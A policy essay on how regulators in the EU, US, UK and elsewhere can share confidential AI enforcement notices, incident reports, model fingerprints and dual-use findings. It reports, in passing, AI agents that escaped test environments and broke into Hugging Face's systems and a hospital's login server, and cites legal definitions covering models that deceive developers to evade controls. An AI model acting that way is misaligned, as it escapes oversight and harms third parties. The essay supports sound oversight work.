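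The limits on use matter because the default rules can be strict. Under the EC–Canada agreement, each side may enforce its competition laws using most of the information it receives, but it may use a notice only for the purposes of the agreement itself. Under the EU–UK text, a British authority would need the sender's written approval before passing a notice's non-public contents to another British authority. If an AI agreement copied that rule, a regulator that learned of a dangerous model might have to wait for approval before it could warn the health service. The sender can avoid this by giving permission in the notice, with a sentence such as "You may share this with public bodies that use the model."

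### A specimen using public facts

The specimen below is addressed to the FTC and uses only what was public in early December 2026.

> This notice from the AI Office to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dated December 2026, is only an illustration and has not been sent. The European Commission has sent a request for information to OpenAI, a California company with customers in the EU and the US, under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. It has not published its questions, which legal entity it wrote to, or which models the request covers. Press reports connect the request with two models whose agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The European Commission is assessing the reply. It has not alleged any misconduct so far, and it has not announced proceedings, measures or next dates. The AI Office expects no effects in the US from this request apart from the company's work in answering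 it, but the case may overlap with the FTC's confirmed inquiry into OpenAI's safety practices. The AI Office will write again before any measure that would affect US users. The contact for this notice is [name, direct telephone number, email, working hours]. The FTC may use the notice without limits because every fact in it is public, and the AI Office will not treat a lack of reply as agreement.

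This is enough for the FTC to connect the notice with its own inquiry and arrange a call. It would probably meet the 1991 standard, since a request for information has little effect on American interests by itself. The fields for the models and the alleged conduct are weak because the AI Office can only point to press reports without confirming them. A waiver from OpenAI limited to those two fields would fix most of that weakness.

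The notice would go out of date as soon as the Commission began drafting an order. "None announced" would then be literally true but misleading, so the specimen promises a second message. Similarly, Article VI(2) of the US–Canada agreement requires a government to give timely notice of significant developments once the other has said that a case may affect its important interests.

### Two faulty versions

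The first is too thin.

> ILLUSTRATION ONLY. The AI Office informs the Federal Trade Commission that it has taken an investigative step under the AI Act concerning a US provider of general-purpose AI models. It will provide further information in due course.

An FTC official could do almost nothing with this notice. The AI Office's August letters alone went to dozens of companies, so the official couldn't tell which company the notice meant, let alone whether the FTC had a case against that company. The notice gives no contact, and "in due course" could mean next week or after the decision. It would fail the 1991 standard, but it might satisfy Article 3 of the EU–UK agreement if that applied to AI law. The AI Office could fix much of the notice by adding OpenAI's name, the stage of the case and a telephone number, none of which would reveal anything confidential.

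The second gives away far more than the recipient needs. The company and all the details are invented.

> This notice is an illustration only. The AI Office is investigating Company X over Model Y. We attach the company's full reply, in which it names the engineer who left the test network open and says monitoring was down for nine hours. Annex 2 contains the prompts that made the model break into a hospital's login server. Our lawyers doubt the AI Act covers testing, but the case team wants a fine of €300 million and expects the company to settle for half.

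The attachment discloses the company's confidential answers and exposes an employee who may have done nothing unlawful. Anyone who obtained Annex 2 could try to repeat the attack. If Company X ever saw the notice, it would learn from the last sentence both the legal weakness in the case and the sum that the case team would accept.

Despite this detail, the recipient still can't evaluate the case. The notice leaves out where the test took place, whether the model is available in the recipient's country, and what might happen to the model or when. The official could improve it by replacing the attachments with "The case concerns the security of a test in California" and the last sentence with "The Commission may open proceedings, which could end in a fine", if the AI Office was free to disclose both facts. This would leave room to explain how an order might affect users abroad.

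## Protecting incident reports and company evidence

A useful notice explains why the authority is acting, and in an AI case the explanation may come from an incident report. These reports are the hardest evidence to share because the developer submitted them to one government in confidence, often before it fully understood the event, and another government could use them to justify a fine. The government that required the report may not have intended it to support punishment. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, describes incident reporting as a way to track severe events and address them promptly.

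Replies to a formal request for information also need protection, but a company writing one knows it may face enforcement and will usually have its lawyers check every line. An incident report due within three days is likely to be franker and to contain more mistakes.

### Who must report, and how fast

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act sets no specific deadline, but the Code of Practice does for companies that have signed it. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved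 the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The table compares these rules with three state laws: California's SB 53 (Counsel Stack reproduces its reporting section), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Rule | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | May the recipient send it to a foreign authority? | Could public-records law expose it? |
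|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | With a waiver or an Article 78(5) arrangement | Possibly, but with broad exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Not on the list of permitted recipients | Exempt from state law |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Unclear | Exempt from state law |
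| Illinois SB 315 | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Not on the list of permitted recipients | Exempt from state law |

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in early December 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Springfield Business Journal reported that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, and BillTrack50 lists its effective date as 1 January 2027 as well.

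The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days at most, according to Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market*. The 2026 amendment has since postponed the high-risk rules, so the relevant duty for frontier models is the one in Article 55.

The state laws set short deadlines but cover few incidents. In New York and Illinois, a "critical safety incident" means one of four things: access to model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Freshfields describes a similar definition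 in California. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so under these definitions OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI. Under the EU's code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report.

Even when an incident meets every definition, the reports are due at different times. If a developer discovered a serious cyberattack by its model on 1 March 2027, its reports would be due in New York and Illinois by 4 March, in Brussels by 6 March and in California by 16 March. The developer would know much more by 16 March, so the four reports might not match. All three state laws allow developers to file amended reports. An authority that shares a report abroad should therefore give its date and mention any later version, so that the recipient doesn't mistake an honest correction for a contradiction.

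### Whether a state may share a report or release it

California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Illinois has an equivalent list. Neither list includes foreign authorities, so an official who treated them as permitted recipients would be taking a risk. Both states must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they send anything.

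New York's wording is broader. The office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it may consider the need to coordinate with other agencies. The law neither mentions nor excludes foreign governments. A lawyer for the developer would probably argue that a state legislature would have named foreign governments if it had meant to include them. A foreign regulator could point out that New York, unlike California and Illinois, didn't write a closed list.

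All three laws exempt incident reports from the state's public-records law. New York extends the exemption to reports that the office has sent to another governmental entity, but a New York statute doesn't control what a journalist may obtain from an authority in London or Brussels. Similarly, if California sent a report to a federal agency, the federal Freedom of Information Act would apply to the agency's copy. That law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but it has no blanket exemption for incident reports like California's. SB 53 also doesn't specify whether the federal agency could send the report abroad.

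In an emergency, a developer may be able to notify a foreign authority directly. All three laws require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The wording covers any law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction" and doesn't limit this to American agencies. If an AI agent were interfering with a hospital in Toronto, the appropriate authority could well be Canadian. No court has tested this reading, but none of the three laws forbids a developer from notifying a foreign agency.

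Foreign governments can't expect to learn much from the states' annual reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Incident information will be anonymised and aggregated, so a country could learn that three incidents had occurred but not that one of them affected its own tax office.

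The EU's access-to-documents regulation lets people request documents from the Commission. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. Most incident reports would probably stay secret while a case was open. They would be harder to withhold in full once the case closed, so a developer should mark the confidential parts when it files a report.

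### What Article 78 protects

The AI Office must treat information it obtains about general-purpose models in line with Article 78. Paragraph 1 requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. *Recital 167*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists the interests this protects: intellectual property, business information and trade secrets, effective implementation of the Act, public and national security, the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information.

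Paragraph 2 limits authorities to requesting data they strictly need. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. Paragraph 3 mostly concerns high-risk systems used by police, border and asylum authorities, so it will rarely affect a frontier developer. Paragraph 4 preserves authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings, including in cross-border cooperation, but it doesn't create a new power to share. The safer view is that "cross-border" here means between member states, since paragraph 5 deals specifically with regulators outside the EU. An official who wanted to warn a non-EU government of an immediate danger could still cite paragraph 4 as a sign that lawmakers didn't intend confidentiality to block warnings.

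The word "obtained" in paragraph 1 may help with short notices. The European Commission's *Commission communication to the Council concerning cooperation with the United States* (1994) explains how officials handled a similar rule under the 1991 competition agreement. They could not pass on what companies had told them in notifications or in answers to questions. But they considered themselves free to reveal that an inquiry was under way, because the Commission had not used its investigative powers to learn that fact. Its standard notice to the US gave the companies' names, the reason for the proceedings and their current stage.

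The AI Office could use the same reasoning to disclose an unpublished request for information, though it would still have to consider whether disclosure could harm the investigation. Giving the "reason" is more difficult, because if an AI Act case began with an incident report, a full explanation of why the AI Office opened it would reveal what the developer had reported. The AI Office could instead write only "a possible breach of the duty to reduce systemic risks".

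In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that Article 78 of the Act fails to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator. Publication can let competitors copy a product, whereas a regulator that examines the same document must keep it secret. EU law already makes this distinction elsewhere, for instance through confidentiality rings, in which a court lets only named people read sensitive evidence. Gauci also cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a company that refused to explain how it scored people's credit. In his account, the court held that an authority or a court, not the company, must decide whether information deserves protection. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a confidentiality claim, after which regulators would automatically see the material in a secure environment.

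The criticism seems too strong as applied to the AI Office and frontier developers. Gauci treats "strictly necessary" as a threshold for disclosure, but in paragraph 2 the phrase limits what an authority may ask for. The Commission can also fine frontier developers that refuse to supply information. Paragraph 5 provides for confidential exchange with foreign regulators, which is different from publication.

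His distinction still helps anyone drafting a notice. An official told that a document is "confidential" may conclude that nobody outside the agency can have it. Sending three facts to one named official in Canberra is far less risky than putting them on a website, but riskier than sending them to a regulator in Paris, because EU confidentiality law doesn't bind the Australian official. Articles 6 to 9 of the EU–UK competition agreement show what can take that law's place.

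### The safeguards in the EU–UK agreement

Suppose the AI Office and a British regulator had an agreement on the same terms, and the AI Office wanted to share part of an incident report. Under the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, they would follow these steps.

Article 6(1) leaves the lawful basis for sharing to each side's own confidentiality and data protection laws, so the agreement adds no power that the AI Office lacks. Domestic law can set strict conditions. According to Kastlová, the Swiss data protection authority can cooperate formally only if the foreign authority guarantees the same help in return. The preamble adds that the Commission can share with the UK only information "obtained through their own means of investigation". This would stop the AI Office from forwarding a report it had received from, say, California. It might also restrict sharing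 of reports that developers file directly with the AI Office, because a developer that files under a legal duty isn't answering an investigator. An AI agreement should therefore mention incident reports by name.

If two authorities have related cases or a common interest, either can ask the other to consider seeking a waiver, which is written consent to share information from whoever supplied it. The other authority has to consider the request but doesn't have to approach the company. No consent is necessary where domestic law already allows sharing.

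Under Article 6(5), a developer's waiver allows the AI Office to share the report but does not require the Office to do so.

Article 7 generally restricts use of the information to competition cases. The sender can lift that restriction, but the rule on evidence is stricter. The recipient may present the information as evidence only in a case on the subject for which the sender first obtained it. The recipient may use it to punish individuals only if the sender's law provides similar penalties, or if the sender gathered it with the same respect for the rights of defence that the recipient's rules require. In the latter case, the recipient can't use it to send anyone to prison. The sender can also attach its own conditions.

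These limits leave one gap in developers' protection. A British regulator that couldn't use the report as evidence in a privacy case might still, with the AI Office's consent, use it as a lead. It could then demand the same documents from the developer under its own powers, and Article 7 wouldn't restrict how it used those copies.

*Limits on onward sharing.* A recipient needs written approval before passing information on, and the approval must name both the information and the authority that will get it. But under Article 6(3), information that reaches one competition authority in the EU may go to the others if their laws allow it. A company that consents to disclosure to "the EU side" could therefore be consenting to 28 recipients (the Commission and 27 national authorities).

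If a journalist or litigant asks the recipient for the document, or domestic law requires its release, under Article 8 the recipient must tell the sender promptly and disclose no more than the law requires. The duty of confidentiality also covers the existence of a request to share information, unless the authority that sent the information agrees otherwise.

Under Article 9, a recipient that discovers an accidental disclosure must promptly inform the sender, and the two must discuss how to reduce the harm, considering the particular risk to the companies or people concerned. The article sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to tell the company. It also covers only accidents, so a deliberate leak would breach Article 8 but wouldn't trigger these steps. For AI incident reports, it would be sensible to set a 24-hour limit and require that the developer be told too, since it may be the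 only one able to close a security hole before somebody exploits it.

All of these protections continue after the agreement ends, under Article 14(6).

### What the FTC may send abroad

The SAFE WEB Act gives the FTC a clearer power to share confidential material than the AI Office currently has. The Act requires a foreign law similar to those the FTC enforces. An official of the foreign agency must certify that the agency will keep the material confidential and use it only for law enforcement, and the agency must show that its own law allows it to keep that promise. The Act's definition of a foreign agency includes organisations made up of states, so the AI Office should qualify as part of the European Commission.

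The power doesn't cover material from antitrust cases. To share that material, the US needs a separate agreement under the International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994, and it signed one with Australia in 1999. An FTC official with two files on the same developer, one about misleading safety claims and one about a merger, could therefore be free to share only the first with Brussels.

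The Act also lets the FTC withhold a foreign agency's material from Freedom of Information Act requests if that agency asked for confidential treatment as a condition of sending it. The AI Office should put this request in the notice, because asking afterwards may be too late. The FTC still can't withhold the material from Congress or a federal court, and a congressional committee could easily take an interest in a notice about an American company.

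Legally, then, Washington could share information about a developer's misleading claims with Brussels more easily than Brussels could share it with Washington. But the FTC might not want to help the EU build a case against an American company. Congress last extended the Act in 2020, until September 2027, so a negotiator shouldn't treat it as permanent.

### Sorting a report about a break-in abroad

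In this invented case, a developer reports to the AI Office that one of its agents entered a Canadian clinic's appointment system during a test in California. The developer has said publicly that an agent left a test environment, but not where it went. The AI Office has sent an unpublished request for information and wants to notify a Canadian regulator with which it has no confidentiality arrangement.

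| Information | What to do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's public statement | Send at once | It is no longer confidential |
| The request for information, its legal basis and the stage of the case | Send at once, on the 1994 reasoning | The AI Office created these facts itself |
| The entry into a Canadian clinic's system, and its date | Ask for a waiver | The AI Office knows this only from the report |
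| The clinic's name and the network addresses the agent used | Ask for a waiver | Canadian officials need them to find the clinic and look for traces |
| The developer's explanation of the cause | Ask for a waiver, or leave it out | It shows whether the problem could recur, but reads like an admission |
| The name of the engineer who set up the test | Keep | It would expose a person without helping the clinic |
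| Patient records that the agent copied | Keep | The clinic already has the originals |
| The prompts and steps that made the attack work | Keep | They could help somebody repeat it |
| The AI Office's view of its legal case | Keep | It isn't part of the developer's report, and Canada doesn't need it |

The sorting exposes an awkward result. The AI Office can tell Canada that it has a case, but not that a Canadian clinic is a victim, which is the one thing Canada most needs to know. It should therefore ask for a narrow waiver on the day the report arrives. A few lines would be enough:

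> The company agrees that the AI Office may tell [authority] that the company's agent entered the systems of [organisation] on [date], and may pass on the network addresses the agent used. [Authority] may use this information to warn those affected and preserve evidence. Any other use requires the company's written consent.

The company's signature doesn't bind the Canadian regulator, so the AI Office would have to get the regulator to accept these limits before sending the details. The office could describe the limits first without revealing the clinic.

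If the developer refuses, the AI Office can press it to contact the clinic and the Canadian government itself. Few developers would want to explain later why they had blocked a warning to a clinic. If patients were in immediate danger, the AI Office could also cite Article 78(4) and send a minimal warning. The legal basis for this is uncertain, so the AI Office should have its lawyers decide in advance when it would do so.

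### Whether sharing discourages reporting

A developer can object that its lawyers will advise it to report less if every report may reach several governments. Competition authorities have taken this objection seriously for decades. In many countries, the first member of a cartel to confess can escape a fine entirely, which is known as leniency. Authorities depend on these confessions to discover cartels, and a company is less likely to confess in one country if its statement could be used against it in another.

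The EU's 2013 agreement with Switzerland forbids the two competition authorities to exchange leniency information without the company's express written consent. Inside the EU, under a 2004 Commission notice, competition authorities tell one another about cases that began with a leniency application, but the others may not use this information to open their own investigation. They may still investigate based on information from other sources. The EU–UK agreement has no clause on leniency and leaves the matter to each side's own law and discretion.

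Leniency is an imperfect comparison for AI incident reporting because a company confesses in exchange for immunity. Anything that makes immunity less valuable therefore weakens its reason to come forward. Incident reports are compulsory, and a developer gets no immunity for filing one, so in theory sharing reports with other governments shouldn't change whether a developer files them.

Sharing incident reports abroad might discourage developers from filing them, and authorities often have no other way to learn of an incident. OpenAI's missing report on the RubyGems episode shows that a developer may stay silent even without any known plan to share such reports abroad. In California, a large developer that fails to report can be fined at most $1 million per violation, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.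 If that developer expected California to forward its report to Brussels, it might risk the smaller fine for not reporting to avoid the larger one. The temptation is weaker for a report due under the AI Act itself, because failing to file it can also lead to a fine of up to 3%. A developer that does report can still reduce its risk by writing vaguely, which is harder to detect than silence.

However, keeping a report secret can also harm the victims of an incident. Suppose that OpenAI had told another government about the Medicare access in confidence before Australia knew of it. Keeping the report secret would have encouraged OpenAI to stay frank, but Australia would have lost time it could have used to change passwords and save logs. The developer's claim to confidentiality is also weakest in such a case. The setup of its test network is its own business information, but its agent's access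 to somebody else's computers concerns their owner at least as much as the developer.

The 2004 notice suggests a way to reconcile the two. An AI agreement could let authorities share the facts needed to protect victims, but forbid the recipient from opening a case or imposing a fine based on the shared report alone. Australia would probably not accept this if it meant ignoring a break-in at its own health insurance scheme. The rule would therefore have to state that authorities may use evidence from the victim's own systems, even if they looked there only because of the shared report.

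## Handling model weights and dual-use findings

Sharing model weights or dual-use findings too freely is more dangerous than doing the same with an incident report. A dual-use finding is a result about a model's abilities that helps defenders and could also help attackers. When an authority overshares an incident report, the developer that wrote it usually suffers most, but a stranger who obtained weights or a dual-use finding could harm people with no connection to the case. A notice almost never has to include the weights, and it can describe a dual-use finding while leaving out most of what an attacker would want.

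### Why the weights should stay where they are

An authority that returns a set of weights may still have a perfect copy, and outsiders can't check whether it does. The deletion duty in *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) doesn't help much, because a promise to delete doesn't prove that no backup survives. Copying is also easy, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

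A developer that runs its model only on its own servers can block a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computers, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it to weaken its safeguards.

Every authority that receives the weights is another place they could be stolen from. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, so none could be expected to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Developers may well have improved since then, but a regulator with a small AI team would struggle to protect the weights even as well as developers do.

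The receiving authority would gain little in return. An ordinary notice already gives it enough information to decide whether to object to an order or warn its hospitals, and it can normally test the model on the developer's machines.

A government can leave model weights out of a notice even in the two cases where they might seem necessary. If the developer has published the weights, the notice can give their location. If somebody has stolen them, a foreign police force may need a way to recognise the stolen copy, but sending a fingerprint of the file is safer than sending the file.

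### Identifying a model without sending it

The version name helps identify a model, but a developer can change the model without changing its name. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, identifies it much more exactly. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size, even a terabyte of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.

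The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and the slightest change produces a completely different one. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible fingerprints, so two different files will virtually never share one by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to make two that do. Nobody can rebuild the weights from the fingerprint either, because its 64 characters can't hold a terabyte of information.

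Suppose the AI Office is investigating a model that an Australian institute may also have tested. The developer calculates the fingerprint of the weights it used in the incident while an AI Office official watches, and the AI Office puts the result in its notice. The Australian institute then asks the developer for the fingerprint of the model it tested. If the two match, both governments have been looking at the same weights. (Large models often consist of many files, in which case the developer can fingerprint each one and then fingerprint the list.)

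Governments can conclude much less from fingerprints that differ than from fingerprints that match. The developer may have stored the same model in another format or rounded its numbers to save space, or a thief may have disguised a stolen copy by changing one number. The fingerprints don't measure how similar two files are. A match shows only that the weights are the same. The model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the filters around it, so the notice should identify those too.

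The official has to watch because a fingerprint that arrives by email shows only that the developer has some file with that fingerprint, not that the file caused the incident. The AI Office would also need a legal basis to pass on a fingerprint it got from the developer, so any waiver should mention the fingerprint.

An evaluation summary can support the allegation. It should include who ran the test, which version they tested, how many times they ran it and which safeguards were on. A summary by the developer is useful but weaker evidence, since the developer chose what to include.

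If the receiving authority doubts the summary, it can ask for a supervised test. Its experts agree on the test with the developer, check the fingerprint of the model on the developer's machine, run the test there and leave with only the scores. Some tests need deeper access. Belfield expected independent testing to require controlled access to the model and "perhaps the weights themselves", and an expert might want to find out how easily retraining removes a safeguard. But experts can run these tests on the developer's premises too, without taking a copy of the model.

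The main drawback of testing on a developer's machines is that the developer's staff could monitor the tests and learn what worries the foreign government. The European Commission can demand that a provider switch off its logs, but a foreign authority would have to negotiate for this. The authority could avoid the problem by testing on its own machines, but it would then need a copy of the weights.

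### Whether the Commission can share its access

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so to assess compliance when a request for information hasn't produced enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.

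Under the implementing act, access can extend beyond source code and weights to inspecting and modifying the state of the system while it is running. The Commission can also set minimum standards for the model's speed, so that a developer can't obstruct an evaluation by providing a version too slow to test.

All of this access is for the Commission and the independent experts acting on its behalf. Neither text mentions foreign authorities, so the Commission can't safely treat Article 92 as permission to share that access with the FTC or a British institute.

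A foreign institute might gain access to a model as an independent expert. The Commission can select experts through an open call, from its scientific panel or by public procurement, and the implementing act does not expressly ban foreign institutes. But an expert must keep what it learns confidential under Article 78 and the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy. Staff of the UK institute could therefore help the Commission test a model but not be free to tell the UK government what they found. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, which could disqualify an institute that tests models under agreements with developers.

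Article 78(5) allows confidential exchange with foreign regulators under a suitable arrangement and doesn't exclude weights. However, it applies only "where necessary", and it is hard to see why a foreign regulator would need the weights when it could have the evaluation results. A regulator that wants to run its own test should ask the developer directly.

### US export control on weights

American law may also restrict where weights can go. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added a control on model weights under the number 4E091, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that it did not cover models whose weights were widely available. It also excluded closed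 models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they exceeded the rule's threshold of 10^26 computing operations.

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the department had not specifically said what would happen to the control on weights.

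A year later, the rule was still legally in effect, though unenforced, because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reached this finding in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May. Pillsbury, a law firm, advises exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

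The rule covers reexports as well as exports, which matters for enforcement notifications. If the AI Office lawfully held an American model's weights in Brussels and sent them to Canberra, the transfer might need a US licence. The department isn't currently asking for one, but an official would be unwise to rely on that, because the transfer can't be undone.

Testing a model on the developer's own servers avoids moving the weights, but American restrictions may still apply. The June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable, for example, could have ruled out even a supervised test by foreign officials.

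Export law can also cover technical data. The US statute behind these rules authorises controls on "technologies and other items", and the EU and the UK have their own rules on exporting dual-use technology. A notice that names the company, the model and the stage of the case is very unlikely to cause a problem, but an annex with source code or a detailed account of how the developer trained the model could. A lawyer should check such an annex before it leaves the country.

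### Describing a danger without the method

A notice about a dual-use finding has to show the receiving authority how serious the risk is, but it can do so without including instructions for causing the harm.

| What the receiving authority needs | Why it needs it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hazard, such as cyber security or biology | To bring in the right ministry | The particular target, organism or piece of software |
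| Severity, with the conditions of the test | To decide how fast to act | The model's outputs and the steps it took |
| Whether the safeguards held | To judge whether ordinary users could do the same | The wording that got past them |
| Who can reach the capability | To know whether the danger comes from the public, approved customers or the developer's staff | Account details and access credentials |

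Cyber ranges offer a good way to report severity. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt an attack without touching a real system. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on such ranges. A report can simply state how often the model completed the attack and how far it got when it failed.

An invented result might read: "With its safeguards switched off, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 20 attempts, while the previous version completed none. The network had no active defenders." An official with no technical training can see from this that the new version is more dangerous, and an attacker learns almost nothing about how the model got in.

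Each of those conditions affects what the receiving authority should do. If the safeguards were off, the result mainly shows what could happen if somebody stole the weights or got past the safeguards. It doesn't show what a paying customer could do today, so the notice should ideally give a second figure with the safeguards on. If the test had no active defenders, it may overstate the danger to a well-protected bank. A small number of attempts makes the success rate less certain. Six successes in 20 is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

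Biological findings need more caution, because the name of an organism or the stage at which a model helped may itself be a hint. The notifying authority will often have to say only that "the model gave an expert significant help with a dangerous biological task." The receiving authority may find this frustratingly vague, but it can still ask for a conversation with cleared experts on both sides.

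### Software flaws that a model has found

A model that is good at cyber security may find flaws in software that millions of people use. If an authority learns of such a flaw during an investigation, warning every friendly government before the software's maker has released a fix makes a leak more likely. Some governments also keep flaws secret so that their intelligence agencies can use them.

The software's maker should therefore be the first to learn of the flaw, normally from the AI developer whose model found it. The authority should check that the maker has been told and send its counterparts a notice without the technical details. The notice could say that the model can find and exploit serious flaws in common software, that the maker of the affected program knows, and that details will follow when a fix is available or after 30 days at the latest. If the fix comes out on day 12,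 a second message tells public bodies to install it. If there is no fix by day 30, the authority can still withhold the details and send protective advice, such as switching off the affected feature.

The 30-day deadline is a judgement. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, but a shorter period makes sense if the public can already use the model that found it. Volunteers maintain a lot of important software, and if they receive reports of a hundred model-discovered flaws in a week, no deadline will be realistic for every flaw. The authority would then have to ask for the most dangerous flaws to take priority. If attackers are already using a flaw, the authority should send protective advice immediately.

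The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, has detailed rules on this kind of delay. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws through a common platform, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The report goes to ENISA and to a national cybersecurity response team, which then passes it to its counterparts in the other member states where the product is on sale.

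This duty would miss many of the flaws that models find. It applies only to the maker of the flawed product, and only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a flaw that a model finds in a sealed test doesn't qualify. If an agent escapes its test and uses the flaw on a real system, as could happen in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, lawyers could argue over whether an agent that nobody told to attack is a malicious actor. Anyone will be able to report flaws voluntarily through the platform, but ENISA has postponed that function to a later phase.

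The national team can delay sharing a report only if handling restrictions wouldn't be enough and the security risks of sharing it outweigh the benefits. If the delay is due to the nature of the information, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) also requires that at least one of the grounds it lists apply.

| Ground for delay | When the delay ends | What it could mean for an AI notice |
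|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects a fix or other remedy within 72 hours | After 72 hours at the latest, if none has appeared | Send the warning now and the details within three days |
| The report alone would be enough to build an attack | When a remedy is available | Withhold a way around a safeguard until the developer has repaired it |
| Recipients can protect themselves with part of the information | When a remedy is available; the full report must then follow | Send protective advice first |
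| The national team is an intermediary between the finder and the manufacturer | When delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties consent | Wait for the software maker and the AI developer to agree |

Most of this could be used in an AI agreement, but the second ground would need a final date. Software makers can usually fix a flaw once they know about it, but a way around a model's safeguards may have no complete remedy and may work on several companies' models. If the authority waited for a remedy before sharing the details, other governments might never get them. The authority would also have to tell every affected developer before other governments, which makes a leak more likely.

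The Act has a useful check on national teams that are too cautious. A team that delays a report must immediately give ENISA its reasons and say when it expects to pass the report on. ENISA normally sees the full report itself. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 16 CRA*, only in "particularly exceptional circumstances" does it get just four facts: that a report exists, what the product is, the general nature of the exploit, and that somebody has raised security grounds. If it sees a systemic risk, it must recommend that the team release the full report. (ENISA's own FAQ uses the phrase "particularly exceptional circumstances" for ordinary delays as well, but the Act keeps the two apart.)

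No intergovernmental body has ENISA's role, so if the US government withheld a warning from the EU, nobody would be in a position to recommend releasing it.

### A notice in three levels

An authority could divide a sensitive notice into three parts, so that the most secret detail doesn't hold up the rest.

| Level | What it contains | Who may read it | How to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The company, model version, stage of the case, type of hazard and any protective advice | Anyone the receiving authority chooses | Email |
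| Restricted | Severity figures, the fingerprint, which safeguard failed, and the names of affected software makers | Named officials at the regulator and the testing institute | An encrypted channel |
| Classified | Methods, details of unfixed flaws and intelligence, if the recipient truly needs them | People with the right security clearance and a reason to know | A government system approved for classified material |

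The official who writes the open part should assume a newspaper will print it, so it can include only facts the authority is free to disclose. A hypothetical one might read: "Company X's model Y, June version, poses a cyber security risk. The European Commission has asked the company for information. Public bodies should not connect the model to sensitive networks until further notice." A hospital administrator can follow that advice without reading anything else.

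For the restricted part, the two authorities could use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that cybersecurity teams already put on messages. Red restricts the information to the people in the exchange, amber allows sharing on a need-to-know basis within the recipient's organisation and with its clients, green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear sets no limit. The labels are a convention and don't override a country's public-records law, so the authorities would still need a legally binding promise of confidentiality.

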